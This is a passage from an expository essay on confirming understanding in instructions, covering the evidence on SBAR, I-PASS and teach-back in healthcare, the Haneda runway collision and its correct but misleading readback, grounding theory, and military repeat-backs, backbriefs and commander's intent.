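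They did not think a well-ordered message was enough. They warned that it is hazardous to let a doctor's response time depend on how well a nurse can argue a case concisely. In Kaiser's delivery units, a nurse or midwife could say "I need you now", and the doctor had to come every time. Readback could not replace this rule, because a doctor can repeat a request accurately and still decide not to come.

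Another Kaiser project came closer to including confirmation. Patients transferred from its Fontana hospital to nursing facilities often arrived at night without important medicines, when nobody who knew them was available. The hospital and the nursing facility each began completing a checklist, and their nurses went over the transfer by telephone. They had to resolve any gap or discrepancy before 5 pm, and the patient could not leave until the transferring doctor had completed the hospital's list. Leonard and colleagues report that many more patients then had their medicines on arrival.

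### Structuring a message and confirming it

A fixed order can prevent some misunderstandings by reducing omissions and making the request explicit. Closed-loop communication catches some of those that still occur. Suppose staff misunderstand 10 messages in 1,000, a fixed order prevents 3 of these misunderstandings, and closing the loop catches 48% of the rest, the share in the earlier illustration.

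| Practice | Misunderstandings | Caught | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed order only | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Closed loop only | 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Both | 7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The two practices may also help each other. A doctor who expects a recommendation may notice when it is missing, much as controllers notice a word out of place in a standard phrase.

The names of SBAR's variants do not always show whether they include confirmation. ISBAR adds an introduction, in which callers identify themselves. ISBAR3 adds read-back and risk at the end. In SBAR-R, however, the last R can stand for "response", which may be no more than "OK". Laerdal's *Reducing patient harm through in situ simulation* gives the R this meaning and lists closed-loop communication as a separate skill.

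I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. If Mr. Holloway's doctor were going off duty, she would tell the night doctor how sick he was, summarize his case, list the tasks for the night, and explain what to do if he got worse. The night doctor might then say, "He's the one to watch. I'll repeat his blood count at ten, and if it has dropped I'll give him blood and call the surgeon."

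This reply is a paraphrase, which could reveal that the night doctor had the wrong priority or misunderstood when to call the surgeon. But she has not said how far the count must drop, so she could have the wrong threshold in mind without either doctor knowing. A summary is useful because it is selective, but the outgoing doctor cannot tell whether the night doctor left something out because it seemed minor or because she missed it.

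### Evidence on SBAR

*Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies that covered 26 patient outcomes. Eight outcomes improved significantly and six did not change significantly. The studies described another eleven as improved but reported no statistical test for them. The remaining outcome was the number of falls at a rehabilitation clinic, which increased, also with no test reported. Serious falls at the clinic decreased, so staff may have begun to report more of the minor ones.

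One of the eight significant improvements was a rise in intensive care admissions, from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000, after nurses at a hospital began using SBAR to report deteriorating patients. The rise is an improvement only if the additional patients needed intensive care and would otherwise have received it too late. This is plausible, because unexpected deaths at the hospital fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions. But De Meester and colleagues compared the hospital only with its own earlier results, so other changes could have contributed.

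Müller and colleagues rated only one study strong, a randomized trial by Field and colleagues in nursing homes. Nurses in some of the homes used SBAR when they phoned doctors about patients taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. These patients' clotting stayed within the target range 4.5% more of the time than that of patients in the comparison homes. Preventable harm from warfarin did not fall significantly (odds ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.4).

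Müller and colleagues rated one other study moderate and the remaining nine weak. In their abstract, they report "moderate evidence" that SBAR improves safety, especially on the telephone, but in their discussion they call the quality of the evidence low, which fits their ratings better.

None of the 11 studies measured how well staff communicated, so results in either direction are hard to interpret. In nursing homes, Devereaux and colleagues found fewer avoidable hospitalizations over six months, while Jarboe found no significant change in hospital transfers over 20 months. Müller and colleagues suggest that staff may have used SBAR less over time.

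McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, reviewed newer evidence for Making Healthcare Safer IV, a series of reviews supported by AHRQ. They rated the certainty that SBAR improves safety as low. They also cite a review by Lo and colleagues, in which trained staff followed SBAR much more closely in classrooms but only slightly or moderately more closely in clinical settings.

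McCarthy and colleagues describe one randomized trial of ISBAR3, a version of SBAR that includes readback. Doctors in seven German intensive care wards used either an ISBAR3 checklist on a tablet or an unrelated checklist about matters such as vaccination and insurance. The trial covered 1,038 admissions and found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care. This is weak evidence against readback, because the doctors received only brief instructions and all three outcomes depend on much more than what doctors say at a shift change.

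Lazzari and Rabottini (2025) combined 29 studies in *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* and reached the much more favourable conclusion that ISBAR reduces medical errors and improves patient safety. Their summary measure is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen score from the ISBAR group is better than one from the comparison group, so 50% means no difference. It was 74% overall and 65% for patient safety.

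Only two studies contributed to the patient safety figure, and Lazzari and Rabottini rated its certainty as very low. Most of the others measured communication skills or confidence. One result was that nurses sent information more often than they received it, which is not a benefit of ISBAR. About 95% of the variation in the studies' results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average means little. Nearly all the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they observed people at a single point in time. Lazzari and Rabottini acknowledge that such studies show associations, not causes, so their conclusion about errors goes further than their evidence.

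*Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication* cites a Norwegian survey in which 95% of ward nurses said that ISBAR had improved treatment and safety, but concludes that researchers still need good clinical trials to establish a safety benefit.

### Trials of I-PASS

The evidence for I-PASS includes larger studies that counted errors directly. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) covered 10,740 admissions in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. It compared the six months before resident doctors were introduced to I-PASS with the same six months of the year afterwards. Many of the same researchers had earlier tested a precursor at one hospital, called SIGNOUT?, which ended by inviting questions instead of asking the receiver for a summary.

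*Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of I-PASS in six Argentine children's intensive care units. The units switched to I-PASS at different times, so the researchers could compare units using it with those that had not yet switched.

| Programme | Receiver's part | Outcome | Without programme | With programme |
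|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNOUT?, one hospital | Questions | Medical errors per 100 admissions | 33.8 | 18.3 |
| SIGNOUT?, one hospital | Questions | Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| I-PASS, nine training programmes | Summary | Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| I-PASS, nine training programmes | Summary | Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
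| I-PASS, six Argentine units | Summary | Preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days | 60.4 | 60.4 |

After the nine programmes adopted I-PASS, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (harm caused by medical errors) fell by 30%, while handoffs took about as long as before. Non-preventable adverse events stayed at about 3 per 100 admissions, which is consistent with the improvement coming from better handoffs rather than healthier patients or laxer counting. The nurses who looked for possible errors knew whether I-PASS had begun, but the two doctors who classified each incident did not.

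The improvement varied greatly between sites. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. Two of these six started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, at least twice the rate at any other site, and they account for about two thirds of the net decrease. At the other seven combined, the rate fell 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1. A hospital that starts with fewer errors might therefore gain much less than 23%.

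In a trial in Argentina, staff followed the handoff format more closely, but preventable adverse events did not change. Jorro-Barón and colleagues report a risk ratio of 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.34). The interval is consistent with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, but it narrowly excludes a 30% fall like the one in North America.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) also reports better handoffs without a significant change in outcomes such as readmissions. Eight of nine handoff elements had improved after 18 months. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector, O'Toole and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result at 32 hospitals. Reported handoff-related adverse events fell by nearly half, according to ACP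 Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Counts of reported events are less reliable than an active search for errors, because they also change when people become more or less willing to report.

McCarthy and colleagues conclude with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events. They note that nearly all the favourable evidence comes from its developers and that neither of the two randomized trials found a significant effect on patients. They suggest that many later studies measured outcomes too insensitive to show a benefit. That may explain the orthopaedic result, but the Argentine trial counted preventable adverse events, as the developers' own studies had.

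They also raised their rating from low to moderate partly because similar methods had worked in fields such as air travel. The aviation tapes add little evidence that a summary at the end of a handoff prevents harm, because they offer no comparison with flights without readback.

### What the receiver's summary adds

In the 2014 study, residents learned a new way to end a handoff as part of a larger programme. They attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-playing, and could study a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and posters promoted the programme. Each site also built the I-PASS format into its written handoff documents. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which elements mattered most.

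Some of their results suggest that the summary was not the main cause of the drop in errors. Readback became significantly more common at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six, although some sites may have been too small to show a real improvement. Medication errors, nearly half of all errors at the start, fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance. If the summaries had mainly caught misheard drugs and doses, medication errors should have fallen more. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1, which is better explained by doctors getting a fuller picture of each patient, whether from the summary, the written document or the outgoing doctor's more orderly account.

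SIGNOUT?, the precursor to I-PASS, invited questions but did not require the receiver to summarize. Errors still fell by 46%, twice the reduction with I-PASS. The SIGNOUT? programme also moved handoffs to a quiet, private place and combined separate handoffs into one for the whole team. Errors can therefore fall substantially without a summary, but the two studies took place in different hospitals, so they do not show that questions work better than a summary.

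Written tools may account for part of the benefit. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which trainees began using a structured electronic tool. Compliance with the handoff procedure rose from 73% to 96%, and communication errors fell by half.

Recordings of handoffs could show more directly whether readbacks expose misunderstandings. Starmer and colleagues recorded 207 handoff sessions covering 2,281 patients and scored whether the receiver gave a mostly or fully correct readback, but they did not report how many misunderstandings the readbacks exposed. Counting the corrections, as the laboratory study of telephone reports did, would provide that number.

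To measure the effect on patients, researchers could randomly assign wards to four groups: usual handoffs, a fixed order only, a receiver's summary only, or both. All four would need the same amount of training and observation, and equally good written documents. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the summary from that of the fixed order and show whether the two work better together.

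Such a trial would need to be large. If the summary reduced errors by 10%, from 18.8 to 16.9 per 100 admissions, researchers would need about 8,000 admissions with it and 8,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% fall in preventable adverse events from 3.3 per 100 admissions, they would need about 45,000 admissions in each group. These figures assume that errors occur independently, so a trial that assigned whole wards would need more admissions. In a smaller trial, researchers could instead ask incoming doctors after each handoff what they planned to do for each patient and compare their answers with the outgoing doctor's list.

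## Correct readbacks that hide a misunderstanding

At the end of an I-PASS handoff, the incoming doctor describes the patients in his or her own words. Pilots normally repeat the controller's words, and a crew can do this perfectly while misunderstanding them. On 2 January 2024, a Japan Coast Guard crew at Tokyo's Haneda Airport correctly read back an instruction to taxi to a holding point, then taxied past it onto a runway where an airliner was about to land.

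### The collision at Haneda

The coast guard's Dash 8, a propeller aircraft carrying six people, was leaving for Niigata with relief supplies after an earthquake the day before. A Japan Airlines Airbus A350 carrying 379 people was approaching runway 34R. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) reconstructs the events from radio, cockpit and flight data recordings.

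| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:44:56 | The tower controller clears the Airbus to land |
| 17:45:10 | The Dash 8's crew call the tower controller for the first time |
| 17:45:14 | The controller tells them "Number one, taxi to holding point C5" |
| 17:45:18 | The first officer reads back "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you" |
| 17:45:21 | The captain repeats "Number one", then "C5", to the first officer |
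| 17:45:25 | The captain calls for the checklist that follows a clearance to enter the runway |
| 17:46:13 | The Dash 8 passes the holding point |
| 17:46:46 | The Dash 8 lines up on the runway |
| 17:47:27 | The Airbus, which has just touched down, hits the Dash 8 |

Five of the six people in the Dash 8 died, and only the captain survived. Everyone escaped from the Airbus before fire destroyed it.

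A holding point is a place on a taxiway where an aircraft waits before the runway, so the crew had no permission to go further. The controller used "number one" to mean that the Dash 8 would take off before the other waiting aircraft, but after the Airbus landed. But the captain later told investigators that the controller had said "line up and wait", which would have let the crew enter the runway. He also remembered a take-off clearance. The recordings contain no exchange between the controller and the crew after the readback.

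The captain had a plausible explanation for the instruction he thought he had received. Other departing aircraft were ahead of him, and he assumed the controller had given him priority because of the relief supplies. The controller actually wanted to fit the Dash 8 between two landings, because a long-haul jet taking off in that gap could have left turbulence in the path of the next arrival. The captain's crew had called the tower 14 seconds after the Airbus received its landing clearance, so they were probably unaware that it was approaching.

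"Number one" was consistent with both the pilot's explanation and the controller's plan. Japan's air traffic manual has a standard phrase for an aircraft's place in the landing order but none for its place in the take-off order. Controllers number departures separately from arrivals, so the aircraft that is number one for departure may not be the next to use the runway.

The crew read the instruction back correctly, and the controller checked the readback. But in the formula for the share of misunderstandings caught, *s*, the chance that the misunderstanding would show in the restatement, was close to zero, so even perfect hearback would not have helped.

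In the cockpit, the captain repeated "C5" but left out "holding point", the only words that told him to stop. If he had repeated them, he might have noticed the conflict with what he expected. But the first officer had just said those words within earshot of him, and they had not changed his mind.

The first officer gave a correct readback and then, within about 12 seconds, began a checklist meant for after runway clearance. The Japan Transport Safety Board's second interim report (2025) adds this contrast to the matters under analysis. Nobody can know whether the first officer misunderstood from the start or understood correctly and then adopted the captain's interpretation. A readback can test only the understanding of the person who gives it, and here someone else was steering the aircraft.

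### What the readback did not cause

The Japan Transport Safety Board lists three factors that probably combined to cause the accident. The coast guard crew thought they had permission to enter the runway, the tower did not notice the aircraft there, and the Airbus crew did not see it until just before impact. If the coast guard crew's reply had revealed their belief, it could have been corrected. The tower and the Airbus crew also had other chances to prevent the collision.

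After the correct readback, the controller watched the Dash 8 turn onto taxiway C5. The turn seemed to confirm that the crew had understood, but a crew heading for the runway would have made the same turn. The board lists the correct readback among the likely reasons the controller missed the incursion. A readback that hides a misunderstanding can therefore do some harm by giving the controller a reason to look elsewhere.

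As the Dash 8 passed the holding point, the controller was looking at a screen to answer a colleague's request about the spacing of arrivals. Seven seconds later a warning appeared on the tower's displays and stayed there for more than a minute, until after the collision. It made no sound, and the controller did not notice it. The tower had no rules for responding to such warnings.

About 15 seconds before the collision, a controller in the radar room saw the Dash 8 on the runway display. That controller expected the Airbus to break off its landing and asked the tower what was happening with the Airbus. The tower controller looked at it, saw a normal approach and did not understand the question. A question about the Dash 8 would have drawn the tower controller's attention to the runway.

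The Airbus crew were landing on a dark, moonless evening. The lights they could have seen on the back of the Dash 8 were white, like the lights set into the runway around it. The stop lights at the holding point were also out of service.

In its second interim report, the board also cites the captain's fatigue and his lack of flights on this type of aircraft in the previous 30 days. In December 2025 it was still analysing the causes and had not issued a final report. The recordings are strong evidence that the readback was correct, but the explanations for the misunderstanding are still provisional.

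After the accident, controllers stopped telling departing crews their place in the take-off order. They resumed on 8 August 2024, once Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, had issued guidance on the practice to pilots and controllers. The ministry also added a sound to the runway warning and made training in crew communication compulsory from December 2025.

### Hearing the words and understanding them

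Psychologists who study conversation use the term grounding for the work people do to establish that they have understood each other. In *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer argue that a speaker's contribution to a conversation is complete only when the speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood it well enough for their present purpose.

Noticing that someone spoke, hearing the words correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant are separate levels of listening. In *Using Language* (1996), Clark adds uptake, in which the listener considers what the speaker proposes and responds to it. Each level needs its own evidence.

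| Level | What it means at Haneda | Evidence the controller could get |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The crew know that the tower is calling them | Any reply with their call sign |
| Heard | They identify the words "holding point C5" | An accurate repetition |
| Understood | They know that they must stop before the runway | A reply that depends on knowing this |
| Taken up | They accept the instruction and intend to stop | A commitment to stop, followed by the stop itself |

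Evidence of success at one level is usually evidence for the levels below it, but not for those above it. A crew who promise to stop before the runway have almost certainly noticed the call and heard most of it.

Clark and Schaefer rank evidence of understanding roughly from weakest to strongest: the listener keeps paying attention, begins a relevant next turn, acknowledges the message, demonstrates what they understood, or repeats it verbatim. Ranking verbatim repetition highest makes sense for a telephone number, where the exact digits matter. For the instruction at Haneda, a demonstration of what the crew had understood would have been stronger evidence than repetition.

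Clark and Susan Brennan explain in *Grounding in Communication* (1991) that people often settle for less evidence of understanding than they could get because speakers and listeners try to keep their combined effort low. A pilot can repeat an instruction quickly because the words are already supplied. Explaining it takes more effort, since the pilot has to compose a sentence and the controller has to work out whether it means the same as the instruction. Saving this effort is sensible until the harm from a misunderstanding would outweigh the effort of the extra check.

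A restatement therefore tests understanding only to the extent that the receiver has to understand the instruction to produce it. A crew can say "To holding point C5, number one" just by repeating the sounds they heard.

The rule also has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the requester thinks there is a probability *m* that the receiver has misunderstood, then hears a reply that seems correct. If a receiver who has misunderstood would give that reply with probability *a*, and one who has understood would give it with probability *b*, then

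probability of a misunderstanding after the reply = *ma* ÷ (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

If a crew that misunderstood an instruction is as likely to give a particular reply as a crew that understood it, the reply doesn't change the probability of a misunderstanding. Suppose, for illustration, that this probability is 2% and that both kinds of crew would repeat the instruction correctly 95% of the time. After a correct repetition, the probability is still 2%, however carefully the controller listens. If only 10% of crews that misunderstood would give the reply, it would fall to about 0.2%. Pilots who mishear a number are already unlikely to repeat the instruction correctly, because they will normally read back the number they heard.

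### Three replies to one instruction

The Haneda instruction is a useful test because its two interpretations lead to different behaviour only after the holding point. The replies below are invented.

| Kind of reply | From a crew who intend to stop | From a crew who think they may enter the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Holding point C5, number one" | "Holding point C5, number one" |
| Paraphrase | "We'll go to C5, first to take off" | "We'll go to C5, first to take off" |
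| Next action | "We'll stop at C5 and wait for your call" | "We'll line up on the runway from C5" |

The repetition fails to reveal the misunderstanding, as it did in reality. The paraphrase fails too, even though the crew have chosen their own words, because both crews expect to go to C5 and to take off first. A reply therefore has to come from the receiver's understanding and also concern a point on which the possible interpretations differ.

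A paraphrased readback can also hide a misunderstanding, because it may only swap in synonyms. A pilot can replace "taxi" with "proceed" without having worked out where to stop, and an AI agent can restate a task in the same way.

The controller can tell the two crews apart by their stated next action only if they say what they will do at the end of the taxiway. "We'll turn onto C5" is not enough, because both crews would make that turn. Military backbriefs apply this idea to whole plans.

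A controller who doesn't suspect that an instruction could be understood another way won't know which point to ask about. Aviation can prepare for this because investigators know that entering a runway without permission is a common and dangerous error. In less familiar work, the requester may need to hear more of the receiver's plan to find the misunderstanding.

The controller could also have made the distinction in the instruction itself. The Japanese manual provides the phrase "hold short of runway" for when traffic prevents an aircraft from entering, but its example for an aircraft joining the runway partway along uses the less explicit "taxi to holding point", as the Haneda controller did. If the controller had said "hold short of runway 34R", a correct readback would have included the explicit restriction. That readback would not have proved that the crew understood, but it would have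 been harder to reconcile with permission to enter.

### Evidence from teach-back

Clinicians apply the same rule in teach-back. They correct anything the patient explains wrongly, then ask the patient to explain it again. A patient can repeat "two tablets twice a day" while planning to take one in the morning and one at night. The clinician can catch this mistake by asking how many tablets the patient will take at breakfast.

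*The Effectiveness of the Teach-Back Method on Adherence and Self-Management in Health Education for People with Chronic Disease* (Ha Dinh, Bonner and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 12 studies. Four studies found that patients knew more about their disease after teach-back. In one, patients with type 2 diabetes followed advice on medicines and diet significantly better than a comparison group. Two others found significant gains in patients' confidence that they could manage their illness.

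Results were weaker for outcomes further removed from the conversation. Five studies reported fewer readmissions or hospital stays, but the differences were not always statistically significant. A study of patients with heart failure found no significant improvement in quality of life.

The gains in knowledge are consistent with teach-back exposing misunderstandings. However, they do not show whether paraphrasing works better than repetition, because patients who answer incorrectly receive another explanation and might have learned as much from that alone. A trial could separate the effect of paraphrasing from that of extra teaching by giving two groups the same time and number of explanations, and asking one group to repeat the instructions and the other to explain them in their own words.

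Unlike pilots, patients often hear unfamiliar instructions and carry them out alone for weeks, so a minute spent on an explanation is easy to justify. A controller handling five aircraft, as at Haneda, cannot spend a minute on each instruction.

### When exact words are better

A paraphrase can itself be ambiguous. If a controller assigns heading 210 and the pilot answers "turning south-west", the controller can't tell whether the pilot heard 210 or 240. Repeating the digits is quicker and leaves nothing to interpret. Clark and Brennan note that when people need to get details such as telephone numbers exactly right, they repeat them verbatim, break them into short pieces or spell them out.

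A small change in wording misled a controller at Kansai International Airport in Japan on 12 October 2011. The controller told the crew of a Hawaiian Airlines Boeing 767 to "hold position", meaning to keep waiting before the runway. The first officer answered "Position and hold", a phrase American controllers had used until September 2010 to tell crews to enter the runway and stop there.

All three pilots believed they had received the old American instruction, so they taxied onto the runway. Less than a minute after the readback, the controller noticed and told the crew of a cargo aircraft about three nautical miles from the runway to break off their landing. Nobody was hurt. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the controller probably did not know the American meaning, and that hearing his own words in the reply had helped reassure him.

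The crew's reply sounded like a repetition of the instruction, but its different word order changed the meaning. A strict comparison of the wording would have caught the error, as would a reply in the crew's own words, such as "entering the runway".

When misinterpreting an instruction would be dangerous, the receiver can read it back exactly and then say what they will do next. At Haneda, such a reply would have been "Holding point C5, number one, will hold short of three four right". The last seven words take about 2.7 seconds at 156 words a minute, the slower speaking rate in Bürki-Cohen's comparison.

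If the first officer already shared the captain's belief, the added words would probably have been "lining up" instead. The controller would then have had 55 seconds after the readback to correct the crew before the Dash 8 passed the holding point. If the first officer had understood correctly, the captain, who was about to call for the checklist, would have heard the first officer promise to stop before the runway.

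## Repeat-backs and backbriefs in military orders

The crew at Haneda could have revealed their mistake by adding one planned action to their readback. Armed forces check the words of an order, its purpose and the plan for carrying it out in separate steps, because an army officer who receives a broad order may have dozens of actions to plan. There is little evidence on how many errors these steps prevent. In a study of four US battalions, subordinates' decisions matched their commander's intent in about a third of cases, even though they had already explained their plans to him.

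### Orders repeated word for word

On a ship, the conning officer directs the ship's movements and the helmsman turns the wheel. According to *Steering the Ship, Continued*, part of a US Navy training manual, the helmsman must repeat every order distinctly and word for word, so the conning officer knows the helmsman has understood it. Sailors call this a repeat-back, another name for a readback.

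*RFPNW 1K*, an assessment for merchant sailors, sets out the steps of a helm order. The officer orders "Steer three four two." The helmsman repeats the order, turns the wheel, calls out the heading every ten degrees, and reports "Steady on course three four two."

The repetition shows only that the helmsman heard the words. That is nearly enough for helm orders, because each standard order has one meaning, which helmsmen learn in training. The headings the helmsman then calls out provide a check on the action, because a helmsman who turns the wrong way will soon call out a heading on the wrong side.

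Artillery crews use the same method for a call for fire. The US Army's dictionary of doctrine, *Operational Terms*, defines this as a standardized request containing the data needed to bring fire on a target. An observer who can see the target radios a fire direction centre, where soldiers who usually cannot see it work out how to aim the guns. The observer sends the request in short parts, and the centre repeats each part before the observer sends the next.

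In a typical request, the observer calls "Adjust fire", meaning that he will correct the aim after the first rounds land, and the centre repeats the phrase. He then gives a map reference, "Grid four one two, six three seven", and the centre repeats all six digits. He describes the target, "Infantry platoon in the open", and the centre repeats that too. Each group of three digits is a distance in hundreds of metres, so if the centre heard "six four seven" instead of "six three seven", it would aim a kilometre too far north. If the centre misses a digit, it answers "say again", because "repeat" on an artillery radio is an order to fire again.

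The centre may also challenge the observer to authenticate by reading out two letters. The observer must answer with the letter that a secret table gives for that pair. The US Army defines authentication in this sense as a security measure against fraudulent transmissions. It helps to establish who sent a message, but an observer who has misread his map can authenticate correctly and still send the wrong grid. Readback does not protect against impostors, since an enemy can confirm that the centre has repeated his false request correctly.

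### Confirmation brief, backbrief and rehearsal

Suppose a battalion commander orders a company to hold a bridge until noon so that the rest of the brigade can cross. The company commander could show what she has understood in several ways, and each could expose a different mistake.

| Practice | When | What she does | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-back | At once | Says "Hold the bridge until noon" | She heard "ridge" |
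| Confirmation brief | Straight after the order | States the purpose, her own task and how it fits with other units' tasks | She thinks the purpose is to stop the enemy from crossing |
| Backbrief | After she has planned | Explains that engineers will destroy the bridge at noon | The brigade would lose its route if it were running late |
| Rehearsal | After she has given her own orders | Acts out the defence with neighbouring units | Her reserve needs 40 minutes to reach a ford that the enemy could take in 20 |

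In US Army doctrine, subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief immediately after the commander issues an operation order. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* lists its contents as the commander's intent, the unit's own task and purpose, and the relationship between its mission and those of other units. The subordinate leaders have not planned anything yet, so they can show only that they know what the commander wants and why.

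The Army's manual for commanders and staffs (FM 6-0) defines a backbrief as a briefing in which subordinates review how they intend to accomplish their mission. The Center for Army Lessons Learned advises commanders to use backbriefs to look for problems in their own plans as well as their subordinates'. For example, if a company commander reports that she has too few soldiers to hold both banks of a river, the mistake may lie in the order. A readback can't reveal this, because a subordinate can correctly repeat an order that is impossible to carry out.

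The terms "backbrief" and "confirmation brief" are not used consistently. *Types of Rehearsals*, an older newsletter from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, uses "backbrief" for two events. In the first, subordinates repeat what the commander wants them to do and why, which the Army now calls a confirmation brief. In the second, they explain how they will do it. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* includes the subordinates' intended method in the confirmation brief as well.

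A rehearsal tests whether the plans of several units work together. *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* (Fawley, 2025) describes how the US Army's 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment runs one on a large terrain model. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and announces an attack at a particular time and place. Scouts state what they would see and how they would report it. The artillery officer names the target he would fire at, engineers describe the obstacles the enemy would meet, and the ground commanders then move across the model and fight their part of the battle. The intelligence officer estimates the losses on both sides, and everyone continues to the next phase with the remaining forces.

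A superior who hears backbriefs separately could miss a conflict between two plans that each look sound alone. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders objectives and deadlines but did very little to coordinate their brigades. At one point, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Each commander could have explained his own plan sensibly without knowing when to help the others.

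### Orders that leave the method open

The US Navy's *Manual of Commands and Orders* (1945) distinguishes an order, which generally leaves the manner of execution to the recipient, from a command. The US Marine Corps' *Combat Orders Foundations* draws the same distinction but notes that people often use the two words interchangeably. By this definition, a helm order is a command. The helmsman decides only how to handle the wheel, so an accurate repetition tells the officer almost everything the officer needs to know.

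A battalion commander cannot dictate every movement, because the enemy will disrupt the plan. The German army responded to this problem in the nineteenth century with *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-oriented command, which relied on subordinates to use their own judgement. The US Army borrowed from it when it added commander's intent to its doctrine in 1982. Current doctrine defines intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It should help subordinates achieve the commander's desired results without further orders, even when events do not follow the plan. Field Marshal William Slim, quoted in The Cove's *Orders Delivery*, considered the intent paragraph the most important in an order and drafted it himself.

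A readback of the commander's intent would reveal little about whether an officer understood it. Gary Klein, a decision-making researcher, collected 97 intent statements that ranged from 21 to 484 words. An officer speaking at 156 words a minute could read back a 200-word statement in about 77 seconds, but this would show only that she had the right text.

If the brigade in the bridge example is two hours late and the company's radio has failed, the company commander has to choose between the time in her order and its purpose. If she thinks she only has to hold the bridge until noon, she will leave, but if she understands that the brigade must cross, she will try to stay. In either case, she would have repeated "Hold the bridge until noon" correctly. Even a backbrief would show how she understood the order only if it covered what she would do if the brigade were late, so the battalion commander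 may need to ask her about that.

Asking a commander to clarify an order can also improve it. At the National Training Center, the US Army's desert training area in California, a brigade commander wrote a long intent statement that consisted mostly of instructions for each unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify his mission, he replied with some frustration that the battalion had to get one task right or another force would not get through. The priority was clearer in this reply than in the written statement.

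### The order to the Light Brigade

On 25 October 1854, during the Battle of Balaclava in the Crimean War, the British commander, Lord Raglan, watched from high ground as Russian troops appeared to be removing guns they had captured from small forts on a ridge. He sent the cavalry a written order to "advance rapidly to the front" and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns," meaning the guns on the ridge.

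Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, was in the valley below and could not see those guns. By the usual accounts, he asked which guns Raglan meant, and Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, waved an arm and said the enemy and the guns were there. Lucan sent the Light Brigade down the valley towards a Russian battery at the far end, with more Russian guns on either side. Of about 670 men who charged, more than 100 died and about 160 were wounded.

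A word-for-word readback would have sounded correct, because Raglan and Lucan agreed on the words "front" and "guns" but not on the places they referred to. Authentication would not have helped, since the order was genuine. In a confirmation brief, Lucan would have had to state the order's purpose. Raglan would have agreed if Lucan had said only that he must stop the Russians from taking the guns away, but saying this might have made Lucan wonder why he was about to charge a battery that the Russians were firing, not removing.

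A backbrief was the check most likely to expose the ambiguity. If Lucan had said that he would send the Light Brigade down the valley against the battery at its far end, anyone who knew what Raglan wanted would have heard the mistake. But Raglan was not there to hear it. The order was marked "Immediate", and Lucan would have had to send a rider back up the slope while the Russians continued to remove the guns. Nolan had not decided on the attack, and he died early in the charge, so nobody can know what he understood.

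This case is harder than Haneda, where the controller and crew could talk directly and neither suspected a misunderstanding. Lucan noticed the ambiguity and asked about it, but the man he asked either did not know the answer or did not make it clear. Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade, also pointed out the guns on all sides, and Lucan replied that they had no choice but to obey. Raglan could have prevented the ambiguity without waiting for a reply by naming the ridge in the order.

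### Whether decisions match the commander's intent

In *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested how well subordinates follow a commander's intent when circumstances change. Four US Army battalion commanders and their staffs each received a brigade order and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

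An investigator studied these orders and devised two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company from its assigned task, although it could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, a company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander first said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether their responses matched his intent.

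Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of these (53%) as matches. In three of the 17, the company commander had stayed in place, as expected, but only because he had misinterpreted the available information. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, Shattuck and Woods count 11 matches, or 34%.

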